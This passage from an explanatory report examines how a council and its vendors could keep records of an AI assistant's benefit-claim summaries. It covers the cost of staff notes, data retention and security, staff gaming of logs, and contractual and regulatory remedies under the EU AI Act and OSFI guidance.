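Staff time costs far more. If an officer takes two minutes to write down the reasons for each of those 10,000 decisions, the notes take 333 hours a day, the work of about 44 people on 7.5-hour days. If the organisation refuses one case in ten, requiring notes only for refusals would cut this to the work of between four and five people. The officer's reasons are likely to be the most expensive part of the record, and software cannot supply them. A cheaper partial substitute is to log automatically which documents the officer opened and how much of the assistant's text the officer changed.

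The record is also a risk to the people it describes. The claimant's prompt includes her injury, her bank balance and, by mistake, an allegation about another woman. Data protection law generally allows organisations to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations may collect too much at the start and plan to cut back later. One practitioner they surveyed believed that the GDPR and other rules require "endless retention" of business records, but for personal data the GDPR requires nearly the opposite.

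Deleting data can also harm the people it was meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British court case about police use of face recognition. The system deleted images of people it did not recognise, which protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly.

The council can reduce this conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. The manual's editions, the standing instructions and the dates of model changes should contain nothing about any claimant, so the council can keep them for many years. It can delete the prompts and memory notes once the time for claims has passed, unless a dispute is still open. After that, a reviewer could still find out which rule the manual contained, but not what the assistant had received about a particular claimant.

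A store of prompts is attractive to thieves because it gathers in one place material that was previously spread across thousands of files. Logging software can also be a weak point. In 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in log4j, a popular logging tool, that put the many systems using the tool at risk.

Several practitioners in the survey feared that leaked records would help competitors, and one worried that a cloud company might use the records for its own purposes. The vendor could cite similar concerns to justify withholding its templates and search settings. These concerns justify limiting who can read the records, but they are a weak reason not to create them.

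### How record-keeping changes behaviour

Chappidi and colleagues call it "accountability capture" when an organisation rearranges its work so that the work can be recorded and accounted for. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand.

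Of the 100 respondents, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, and some described colleagues becoming more careful about what they wrote down.

But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Almost half (47%) said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which helps to explain the resistance. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling", and others had seen colleagues become less active or less focused. Officers who expect their managers to count their mistakes have a reason to write notes that protect themselves.

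The evidence that staff falsify records is limited. Only one respondent described staff altering records in bulk for an audit, and said they did it to meet performance targets. The paper lists falsification, delayed entries and favourable classification of events as things people might do, but it does not report how often any of them happen. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and nobody checked their answers against records. The survey shows that these problems occur, but its percentages may not apply to councils or banks.

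In the paper's example of office attendance, when employers began to count how often staff swiped their entry cards, some people came in, swiped and left, a habit known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. Similarly, once officers know that reviewers check the log of documents they open, they may open every bank letter for a few seconds without reading it. The log would still be accurate, but no longer good evidence that anybody had considered the letter.

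A hash chain with outside timestamps would expose somebody who edited records before an audit and changed them back later, but it would not expose an officer who wrote a misleading note on the day of the decision. Keeping the records out of staff appraisals might reduce the motive to manipulate them, although managers may be reluctant to ignore evidence of poor work.

### Four proposed remedies

The obvious remedy is a contract that requires each company to keep and share its part of the evidence. Article 25 of the AI Act already requires a similar written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, setting out what information and technical access the provider will get. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. But the agreements are meant to help the provider comply with the Act, and they need not give the council anything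 to show the claimant.

Contracts also depend on bargaining power. Canadian institutions asked their regulator, OSFI, what to do about vendors that refuse to share enough documentation. In its letter on *Guideline E-23*, OSFI made no exception and left each institution to make sure that its vendors provide what it needs. *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions* observes that the guideline adds to the complexity of already complicated contracts. A large bank can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a small council that rents one feature of a case-management package may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

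The council should therefore concentrate on four demands. The most useful is that the vendor's software save the full prompt, including the retrieved passages, in the council's own file each time it produces a summary. The council would then have the March paragraph without asking anyone for it. The council also needs notice of model changes, a promise that the vendor will stop deleting records when asked, and a copy of the logs when the contract ends or the vendor fails.

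If the council pinned the model version, fixing the assistant to one dated release, it would know which model produced the summary and prevent an unannounced switch. But it would have to trust that the name still refers to the same model, and providers eventually retire old versions. Pinning also would not have prevented the error of 12 May, which began with an outdated page in the document store. The council would have to pin its manual too, or at least record which edition each search used.

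A cheaper option is a shared identifier, a random reference number that the council's software could give each request and that the vendor, the model provider and the host could store with their own records. Without this number, an investigator might have only approximate times to pick out the claimant's request from the thousands that reached the provider that afternoon. The number should not contain her name or case number, so that only the council can connect it to her. An investigator could use it to match the surviving records, but not to tell whether any are missing.

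The remaining proposal is to let reviewers examine confidential evidence without publishing it. Article 21 of the AI Act lets a competent authority request the logs that a provider controls, and the authority must keep them confidential. This answers much of the trade-secret objection, but it helps only if an authority uses the power and the logs still exist. Only the authorities that enforce the Act have this power, and they may not include the tribunal that hears a benefits appeal. A council that wants its own reviewers, or a tribunal on request, to see the vendor's search settings should write that access into the contract before the first claim arrives.
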